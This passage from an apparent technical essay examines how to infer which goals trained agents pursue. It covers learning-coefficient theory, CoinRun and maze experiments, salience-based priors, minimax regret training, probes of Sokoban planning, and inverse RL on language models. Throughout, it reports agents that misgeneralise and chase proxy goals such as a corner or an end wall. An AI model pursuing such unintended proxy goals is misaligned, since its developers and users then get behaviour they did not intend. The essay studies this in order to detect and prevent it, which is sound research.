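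Suppose a program misreads a symbol with small probability $\varepsilon$ each time it reads it, and the loss is the square of the probability of a wrong output. If a single misreading spoils the output, the loss is about $\varepsilon^2$, and the symbol contributes 1/2 to the LLC. If the program reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, the probability of a wrong output is about $3\varepsilon^2$, so the loss is about $9\varepsilon^4$ and the contribution falls to 1/4.

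The posterior therefore favours an error-tolerant program over an equally accurate one of the same length that doesn't tolerate errors. It may even favour a longer program over a shorter one, whereas an analyst who counted symbols would prefer the shorter. If the contributions add up, protecting 40 symbols in this way lowers the total by 10, which would offset a voting routine of up to 20 unprotected symbols.

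This preference for error correction could matter for goals that overlap in training. A corridor network that responds to both the coin and the end wall might keep working when noise disrupts its response to either one. If so, the posterior could favour the mixture over either single goal, while a sparse prior would rule it out. Nobody has shown that this happens in trained agents, and it is not known whether gradient training shares the preference at all.

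### From loss to regret

All of this concerns networks that predict. An agent has no list of right answers, and its own behaviour determines what data it collects. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents by replacing loss with regret, $G(w)$. This is the expected return of the best available policy minus that of the policy with weights $w$. Their generalised posterior gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to

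$$\phi(w)\, e^{-nG_n(w)}$$

where $\phi$ is the prior and $G_n$ is an estimate of the regret from $n$ trajectories. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced those trajectories. The estimate corrects for this by giving each trajectory more weight if the policy under consideration would have been more likely to produce it, and less if it would have been less likely.

They prove that the free energy has the same form as before, with regret in place of loss:

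$$F_n \approx nG_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The proof requires that no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds when every action has a predictable result and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails if luck can raise a trajectory's return above that expected value. For solutions that aren't optimal, the formula needs a further condition that researchers have to check in each case.

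Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one. Let $\delta\lambda$ be the amount by which the complex solution's LLC is higher, and $\delta G$ the amount by which its regret is lower. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the odds in favour of the simple solution:

$$\text{odds} \approx n^{\delta\lambda}\, e^{-n\,\delta G}$$

The posterior switches to the complex solution when $n/\log n = \delta\lambda/\delta G$.

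In the corridor example, suppose the coin lies behind the agent in 5% of training runs. An agent that only seeks the end cell never collects the coin in those runs, and if the coin is one step away, it loses a reward of 1 each time. The regret gap is then 0.05. Suppose also that seeking the coin has an LLC 10 higher, a figure chosen only for illustration. The ratio of the LLC difference to the regret gap is then 200, which puts the switch near 1,460 trajectories.

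| Trajectories | Odds for the end cell, coin moved in 5% of runs | Odds for the end cell, coin never moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 190 million to 1 | $10^{30}$ to 1 |
| 1,400 | 11 to 1 | $3 \times 10^{31}$ to 1 |
| 1,500 | 1 to 6.5 | $6 \times 10^{31}$ to 1 |
| 2,000 | 1 to 26 billion | $10^{33}$ to 1 |

The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the free energy. If the LLC gap stays at 10, the switch comes at about 650 trajectories when the coin moves in 10% of runs and at about 9,100 when it moves in 1%. These figures leave out the prior and other terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, which could shift the switch considerably when $n$ is small.

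When the coin never moves, the regrets are equal and the odds favouring the simpler solution grow as $n^{10}$. In the earlier Bayesian calculations, which compared two exact hypotheses, the odds in a tie stayed at 4 to 1 after any number of training runs. Here each solution is a region of weights, most of which only approximate it, and more data rules out weights with smaller and smaller errors. The region shrinks faster for the solution with the higher LLC, so that solution's share of the probability keeps falling even though no run distinguishes the two goals.

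If gradient training behaved like this posterior, more training of the same kind would make the simpler policy more likely, and even a few runs with the coin moved would eventually reverse the outcome.

### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in an agent trained by ordinary gradient methods. The environment is an 11 by 11 grid of open cells surrounded by walls. A mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by the number of steps taken. The agent sees the whole grid and chooses its moves with a network of 15 convolutional layers, a type commonly used for images.

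Two settings varied. The first, $\alpha$, is the fraction of training levels in which the cheese can be anywhere. In the rest it is always in the top-left corner. The second is the discount factor $\gamma$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the problem is the corridor's in two dimensions, and earlier work had found that agents trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. When $\alpha$ is 1, the corner has no special role. In between, agents usually passed through a series of distinct policies:

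| Phase | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, with equal probability, wherever it is |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it is on the way |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is |

The researchers also defined a phase 2a, in which the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. They identified each phase automatically by measuring how far the agent's action probabilities were from the nearest policy of that type. The grid has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

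They estimated the LLC in 25 agents trained separately with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, because these settings most often produced two clear transitions. The average LLC was 28.4 in phase 1, 126.2 in phase 2 and 328.7 in phase 3. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as expected from the theory.

The discount factor provides a further check. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, delay reduces the return only slightly, so wandering towards the corner is almost as good as going straight there. This smaller regret gap should delay the switch, and agents with a higher $\gamma$ did stay in phase 1 for longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an $\alpha$ of 0.6 or 0.7, they went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, skipping phase 2b.

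The results for $\alpha$ are less tidy. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of training steps before an agent moves from phase 1 to phase 2b:

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

It was never wrong by more than about 9%. They had argued that varied levels give the agent more reason to leave phase 1, but in this formula a higher $\alpha$ delays the move to phase 2b. This is possibly because heading straight for the corner earns less reward when the cheese is there less often, which would also narrow the regret gap.

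Stopping one of these training runs at about 2,000 steps would have produced a competent agent that headed for the corner, even though the cheese was elsewhere in most of its training levels. Elliott and colleagues use this to criticise the usual assumption that early policies are rough versions of later ones. They argue that an early policy can be a different algorithm that persists because it is simpler. They say goal misgeneralisation is arguably an example, and note that Langosco and colleagues had also proposed a bias towards simplicity as its main cause.

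The experiment supports this account without establishing it. Regret fell as the LLC rose, but many theories of learning would predict that better policies are more complex. A more demanding test would compare solutions with the same regret but different LLCs and count how often training ends at each.

It is also unclear whether the estimates measure the LLC as the theory defines it, which is by arbitrarily small changes to the weights. With the settings used, an estimate of 328.7 means that the altered agents had on average about 0.33 more regret than the original, which is a large change in behaviour when the cheese is worth at most 1. Regret also has a maximum, so it can't rise as much for an agent that already does badly, and this may explain part of the difference between phases. The ranking of the phases is probably more reliable than the estimates themselves.

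### From policies back to rewards

The LLC measures the complexity of a set of weights that implements a policy, while a simplicity prior in IRL concerns the complexity of a reward. A simple reward can require a complex policy, and a complex reward can have a simple optimal policy. For example, a short reward such as "win at Go" may need an elaborate policy. In the corridor, suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.37 for moving right from cell 1, 0.52 from cell 2, 0.18 from cell 3 and 0.95 from cell 4, each only once. This reward takes many digits to state, but "always go right" is an optimal policy for it.

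Two rewards that lead to the same policy are compatible with the same network, and a network has only one local learning coefficient (LLC) at a given solution and loss. The LLC therefore can't distinguish a reward from its shaped version, or a goal from a habit that always produces the same behaviour. At most, it can help explain why training produced that policy instead of another.

An analyst could still use the LLC to compare "reach the coin" with "reach the end cell" by training one network to seek the coin wherever it lies and another to seek the end cell, then estimating the LLC of both on the original training runs, where the two goals agree. The choice of runs matters because the LLC depends on the data. The LLC gap of about 200 between the mouse's second and third phases was measured on levels where the cheese often moved. The gap could be much smaller on levels where the cheese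 never moves, because damage to the part of a network that tracks cheese elsewhere does not worsen performance there.

The LLC isn't constant even for a fixed policy. In every run, Elliott and colleagues saw the estimate fall gradually during phase 3, although the mouse's behaviour and regret hardly changed. They interpret this as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. A drop in the LLC is therefore no evidence that an agent's goal has become simpler, since the agent may be behaving exactly as before with different weights.

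The remaining gap is between the posterior and the training process. The free energy formula describes a learner that averages over every setting of the weights. SGD follows a single path from its starting point and may never reach a region to which the posterior gives high probability. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two an open problem, and they treat the theory as a source of predictions to test.

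*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a process that follows the gradient with added random noise. It finds that among perfect solutions the process drifts towards those with more directions in which the loss stays at zero, and that this drift becomes extremely strong close to them. The paper leaves open whether a similar result explains how ordinary SGD moves among solutions that are only nearly perfect, where a trained agent usually ends up.

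## Testing an attributed reward on small agents

Small agents are cheap to train and easy to place in new situations, so an analyst can check a simplicity prior against what training actually produces. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the tied hypotheses, including a plain habit, and write down the probability that the prior gives each.
2. Build environments in which the hypotheses predict different behaviour.
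3. Check that the agents still act competently there.
4. Score the prior's predictions against the agents' behaviour, and compare the result with a simple baseline.

A test environment can easily fail to separate the hypotheses. Suppose the coin is moved to cell 2 of the corridor and the agent starts in cell 1. An agent heading for the end cell still picks up the coin on its way, so moving the coin doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers such cases, using the true goal and a proxy, meaning a rival goal that training might produce instead. A level fails to distinguish the two if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It distinguishes them if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen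 amount.

This definition was written for training, where a level is useful if it penalises even some of the policies that serve the proxy. Such a level can still be a poor test. If walls cut a mouse off from the corner of a maze but not from the cheese, a mouse that wants the corner gains nothing from any move and may reach the cheese by accident. In the best test levels, each hypothesis makes a definite prediction and the predictions differ.

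An agent that gets stuck in a new layout also reveals little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues check for this with Orseau and colleagues' test of whether an agent or a device better explains a path. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of an agent for paths that headed to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule, not from trained networks, and gave every candidate goal equal prior weight. They add that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

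Predictions can be scored by the average surprisal, in bits, of what each agent does. In the retraining experiment proposed earlier, each copy of the corridor agent is in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 2. The position language predicts that 80% of the copies will go right, the object language predicts 20%, and a coin toss predicts 50%.

| Copies that go right | Position language | Coin toss | Object language |
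|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.92 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 1.32 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1 | 0.92 |

A lower score is better. The position language scores better than a coin toss only if more than about 66% of the copies go right. At 70%, chance could easily explain its advantage in a sample of 100 copies, but probably not in a sample of 1,000. Testing one copy in 1,000 layouts would not be a substitute, because it would show what that copy pursues but not how often training produces such agents.

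### What the CoinRun agent pursued

CoinRun is the best-known case in which goals that fit the training behaviour equally well predict different behaviour in a new setting. Its agents ran past the coin when it was no longer at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation and did not score the predictions of any prior. They trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode.

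The researchers also varied how often the coin had a random position during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin in the tests, and more variation helped further. The researchers counted agents that reached the end without the coin separately from those that died or got stuck. They estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, given that it would sometimes run into the coin by accident. Even agents that had never seen the coin moved during training missed it less often than this estimate, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

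"Go to the end" was too loose a description of the agents' goal. Each agent had two outputs, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. To test whether the actor was also seeking the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same target should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

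This is strong evidence against "reach the wall" as a description of the actor's goal. For the corridor agent, the equivalent finding would favour "always go right" over "reach the end cell". A level where the only way forward begins with a long detour to the left would help show whether "move right" is a goal the agent plans for or a tendency to press one button.

### Is going to the end simpler?

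Whether the agent learned the simpler goal depends on the language used to describe the goals. The relevant comparison is between "go to the end" and "collect the coin", and as in the corridor, either can be shorter depending on the language. One version of the argument that simplicity explains the result instead compares "go to the end" with "collect the coin and go to the end". The first is shorter in almost any language, but only because the second contains it.

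Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why a proxy might be easier to learn. It may rely on features that the network's inductive biases favour, or it may be denser, giving the agent more frequent opportunities to achieve it. In CoinRun, almost every step to the right brings the agent closer to the coin, so training can reinforce moving right throughout a level. This would make "move right" easier to learn even if it took more bits to state than "reach the coin".

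Another of their environments separates density from length more clearly. An agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. "Collect keys" is about as long as "open chests", but the agent can collect a key before it can open a chest.

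They also found agents pursuing a goal that no longer earned as much reward in training as the intended one. They trained agents in mazes with cheese near the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. A rule that picks the shortest reward function consistent with optimal behaviour in training would have excluded the corner as the goal as soon as the cheese could be elsewhere.

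In a further test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour over shape. "Reach yellow things" and "reach lines" each need one feature, so their description lengths are about equal, and counting features doesn't predict this preference.

### The preferences of 298 agents

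Brown and Young studied the same kind of tie on a much larger scale. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape. An agent trained to reach a red cross might have learned to seek red things, crosses, only red crosses, or any object, and all four goals fit its training equally well.

Training used three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which make twelve objects. The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. Another 190 agents came from training sequences in which some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers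 recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chose between objects by the Boltzmann rule. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. A reward attribution can therefore be a good summary of a small agent and a good predictor of its choices in new pairs.

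Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Both teams used convolutional networks, so "networks prefer shape" is too broad to use as a prior. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The balance between shape and colour differed even between agents trained on red objects. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and valued diamonds only weakly.

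Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents trained on more varied features also pursued more of the test objects.

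### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training sequence alone, using a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent with ten numbers $w$ instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object is a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros marking its colour and shape, and its value to the agent is

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot Bw$$

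where the matrix $B$ records how readily this kind of network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The entries of $Bw$ are the values of the individual features, so a red cross is worth the value of red plus the value of cross. When the choice is between an object and nothing, the agent reaches the object with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

The model simulates each training stage by changing $w$ to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. It includes an entropy bonus, which stops the goal's value from growing for ever. Without distractors, every small change to $w$ points in the same direction, $B^\top\phi$, until the goal's value reaches a target $v^*$. If training continues to that point, the result is

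$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot Bw_{\text{old}}}{\|B^\top\phi\|^2}\,B^\top\phi$$

This is the closest point to $w_{\text{old}}$ at which the goal has the value $v^*$. The settings of $w$ that give the goal this value form a plane perpendicular to $B^\top\phi$, so any other point on the plane is further from $w_{\text{old}}$. Training on a new goal therefore makes the smallest change in $w$ that fits the goal.

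We can rewrite this in terms of the feature values $u = Bw$. Let $M = BB^\top$. The change in the feature values, $\Delta u$, is the one that minimises

$$\Delta u^\top M^{-1}\Delta u \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi \cdot (u_{\text{old}} + \Delta u) = v^*$$

If the network never confused features, $M$ would have each feature's salience $m_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The quantity to minimise would be $\sum_i (\Delta u_i)^2/m_i$, so a given change in a feature's value would add less to the sum if the feature were more salient. Two features of the goal would share the change in proportion to their salience. If they were equally salient, they would split it equally, as under an L2 penalty.

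The fitted salience is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, which explains why red loses to cross but beats diamond. The next table shows the result of applying the formula to the fitted matrix, including its terms for confusion between features, with $v^* = 1.43$. For simplicity, every feature starts with a value of zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
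|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the third row, training on red diamonds has already made red valuable, so a red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.60 and needs only another 0.83. Crosses therefore gain little value. At the end, a red diamond is worth 1.67 and a red cross 1.43, so the model predicts that the agent will still slightly prefer its original goal to the one it was trained on last. When the order is reversed, crosses keep most of the value they gained in the first stage. Brown and Young observed this order effect in their agents, mainly for crosses and only when the two goals shared a feature.

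The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the extra surprise an observer would have from using the model's predictions instead of the agents' true frequencies. They compared the model with several alternatives. They also fitted each model to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two.

| Model | Error, all agents | Error, one stage to two |
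|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, with no confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices gives an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for any model that uses the Boltzmann rule. By that standard, the training sequence alone accounts for nearly 80% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. The model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. That fell to 79.0% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the model's success came from predicting whether agents would reach any object.

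Predictions get much worse when they leave out the earlier training stage, but only slightly worse when they ignore the order of the stages. For most predictions, knowing which goals an agent was trained on therefore matters more than knowing their order.

### Salience and history as a prior

The formula for training on a new goal can be read in terms of a prior over feature values, a Gaussian centred on the agent's old values with covariance $M$. The formula gives the most probable values under this prior once we require the new goal to have the value $v^*$. An analyst could use this prior in Bayesian IRL instead of one based on description length. Both favour small departures from a starting point, but the Gaussian's starting point comes from the agent's history, and its penalty for each departure comes from measurements on similar networks.

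The two kinds of prior can give quite different answers. For an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the very short description "reach crosses" explains everything it did in the second stage. An analyst who relied on it would fail to predict that the agent also pursues blue diamonds. A penalty on the number of features makes this mistake worse, because including preferences left over from the first stage lengthens the description without improving the fit. The penalty also doesn't help with the agents trained on one object, because "red", "cross" and "diamond" count as one feature each.

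Brown and Young did not include a description-length prior in their comparison, so the evidence against one is indirect. They have released their data and code, so an analyst could define a language, convert its description lengths into predictions and score them on the same 276 pairs. The test would be fair only if the analyst chose the language before looking at the salience numbers. Otherwise, the analyst could fit the language to those numbers, for example by giving crosses a short word and diamonds a long one.

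The salience prior is also laborious to use, because measuring $M$ requires training and testing many agents. The yellow gem suggests that those measurements may not transfer. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages. Their model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may not suit other goals. When there are distractors, training also lowers the value of their features, so the smallest-change formula no longer holds exactly.

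Each agent was trained with only one random seed. Many agents share each feature, so the averages are probably reliable, but the result for a case such as the red diamond comes from a single network. If ten more networks were trained on red diamonds, and half pursued red things and half pursued diamonds, the model's prediction would need to be a probability over kinds of agent. The data can't show whether networks would split this way.

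### The same reward under a different training objective

The training objective can also affect which goal an agent learns, even when the reward function stays the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with minimax regret, in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent trains on those.

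They prove that training an agent to maximise its average return can leave it pursuing a proxy. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ on average, because it loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$. In the corridor, if the coin is moved in 1% of runs, an agent that seeks the end cell loses at most 0.01 on average.

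Under minimax regret, a small $\alpha$ does not protect the proxy in this way. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and hence on any mixture of levels it meets later. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them.

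The experiments used three small grid environments and values of $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0 and 100%. In one environment, a mouse searched for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. The trade-off between regret and complexity described by Elliott and colleagues would also allow this behaviour. Every method based on regret produced mice that pursued the cheese when it was elsewhere in only 1% of levels. The most flexible adversary, given exact calculations of regret, succeeded in all three environments at every non-zero $\alpha$ tested.

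Regret-based training did worse than ordinary training in a version of the keys-and-chests task when the same adversary had to estimate regret from the agent's past results. High returns were hard to find by chance in the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

The description lengths of "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are the same under both kinds of training. A prior based only on those lengths therefore makes the same prediction for both, and at $\alpha = 1\%$ it would be wrong about one of them. But this result concerns near-ties, in which a few training levels do favour the cheese, and minimax regret works by finding those levels and using them more often. It can't do this when no level separates the goals and the adversary can't create one. Letting the adversary edit levels to separate the goals prevented the failure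 even at $\alpha = 0$.

In another of the three environments, the mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, and the dish was the proxy. The researchers made the dish more salient, to encourage the mouse to rely on it, by representing it in six identical layers of the mouse's input and the cheese in only one. The extra copies add no information and do not shorten the phrase "reach the dish". However, ordinary training worked better here than in the corner task, and needed the dish and cheese to be apart in only about 1% of levels.

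Abdel Sadek and colleagues also moved the cheese around a single maze and recorded where the trained mouse could still collect it. The mouse succeeded at more positions as $\alpha$ rose or the training method improved. Agents between the two extremes therefore fit neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" well. A list of tied hypotheses should allow for goals that depend on the situation, and looking inside a network that has such a goal helps.

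### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues examined one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues, a network trained with the cheese in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divided, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after they controlled for the number of steps to it. That distance is irrelevant to a mouse that can't walk through walls, so the network seems to respond to cheese that looks close. A reward that reproduced this behaviour would be longer and stranger than either "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner".

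Eleven channels in the middle of the network track the cheese. The researchers edited these channels to redirect the agent to a chosen square, and measured success by the average probability per step that the agent would follow the path there. On 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, editing one number out of 32,768 gave a score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. The agent was hardest to redirect to squares far from the route to the top right corner. The edits thus change one influence on the agent's movements, but its tendency to head for the corner remains.

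A second set of experiments helps decide whether the channels contain something like a reward. The researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and again with the cheese removed, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any. Adding it did not change how often the agent went for the cheese. They built a similar vector for the corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not push the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

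If the cheese vector encoded how much the agent valued cheese, adding it should strengthen the agent's pursuit. The agent passed up the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes, so there was room for an increase. The results fit better with a signal that cheese is at a certain place, which other parts of the network then use. I would call this a goal representation in a limited sense, because it specifies a target and helps cause movement towards it. It is not an encoded reward, since the researchers found nothing that assigns values to the cheese and the corner and compares them.

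The CoinRun critic is closer to an encoded reward, because it outputs an estimate of future reward. But the actor doesn't use that estimate when it chooses a move, and in the permeable-wall test the actor and critic had different targets. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the planner in a planner-reward pair, using an agent trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent had no built-in model of the game, and its network performed three rounds of computation before each move.

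They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that read the network's activity at a single square did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed much of this information. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

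These routes grew step by step, several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes dropped a short route that was blocked in favour of a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate. During training, the routes appeared at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given this extra time.

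To test whether the agent used the routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long way to the solution. They edited the network's activity so that it represented the long way. The table shows how often the agent solved the level the long way after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
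| Agent's own path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good causal evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, so a fixed habit describes it poorly. But in every success in the table, the agent still solved the level. The edits changed how it reached its goal but didn't change the goal. Bush and colleagues have therefore located plans but not a reward. The agent tends to replace bad routes, which suggests that something in the network evaluates them, but the evidence for this comes from examples, and the researchers did not isolate a score that the network assigns to each plan.

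Decoded plans could still help test an attributed reward. Suppose every target in training is red and lies next to a wall, and the analyst then builds levels with red squares in the open and blue squares by the walls. The decoded routes would show where the agent intended to push each box before it moved. If it planned a route to a red square but failed to complete it, the analyst could attribute the failure to its competence rather than its goal. Behaviour alone often fits both explanations equally well. The analyst would first need to check the probes in the new levels, because a probe trained on familiar boards may decode the network's activity incorrectly on unfamiliar ones.

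## Attributing goals to large language models

The Sokoban agent had one kind of task and few plausible goals. Developers train a large language model on text that describes almost every goal people have written down, and then on many kinds of task. The list of reward hypotheses is therefore far longer, and rerunning the training a thousand times to see which goals emerge is not feasible.

### Rewards over text

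A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text, so the analyst knows the dynamics exactly. But there are too many states to assign each one its own reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible completions of 20 tokens.

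Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores whole completions. The language model learns to score well, but pays a penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $p$ is the prompt, $o$ the completion and $\beta$ the size of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(o \mid p) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid p)\, e^{R(p,o)/\beta}}{Z(p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(p,o) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(o \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid p)} + \beta \log Z(p)$$

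This is the earlier formula for entropy-regularised agents, with the original model replacing uniformly random choice. Anyone with both models can compute the reward of any completion, up to an additive constant that depends only on the prompt. A completion whose probability doubled has a reward $0.69\beta$ higher than one whose probability stayed the same. But every change to a model, even an unintended one, corresponds to some reward. To learn more than what is already clear from the policy, the analyst has to restrict the possible rewards here too.

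### Two attempts to recover a training reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward by comparing non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the originals. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text, plus a constant. They adjusted only the weights and the constant, and used no prior.

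On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred rewards classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. Both did slightly better than the toxicity classifier that had supplied the training reward, so a perfect copy of that reward would have scored lower. The test therefore measures how well the inferred rewards agree with toxicity labels, not how well they recover the training reward.

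Joselowitz and colleagues kept a separate reward function from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well but gave them different average rewards. Some strongly penalised toxic sentences, while others strongly rewarded clean ones. These differences don't show that the functions disagree, because rescaling the rewards and adding a constant can make the averages of any two such functions match exactly without changing which completion is better. The averages therefore don't support the researchers' view that the variety is a strength because it might reflect differences in human preferences. Evidence of a real disagreement would be sentences that the functions rank in opposite orders.

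*The Alignment Auditor* also uses a weighted sum of fixed features, but estimates a posterior over the weights. The prior is a zero-mean Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. Like an L2 penalty, this prior spreads weight across features that occur together and does not favour rewards with few features. The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two completions, one from the trained model and one from the original.

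| | Joselowitz and colleagues | *The Alignment Auditor* |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | Weighted sums of fixed features | Weighted sums of fixed features |
| Prior | None | Gaussian, equal for all weights |
| Data | Toxic and non-toxic outputs | Pairs of completions from before and after training |
| Accuracy | 84% and 89% of sentences | 75% and 77% of toxicity pairs, 73% of helpfulness pairs |
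| Ambiguity that remains | Many rewards classify equally well | Features that occur together |

*The Alignment Auditor* obtained its accuracies from Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It processed the data in five rounds and reported that the posterior shrank each time, which it interprets as reduced ambiguity. However, its approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the fact that different reward functions fit the data equally well.

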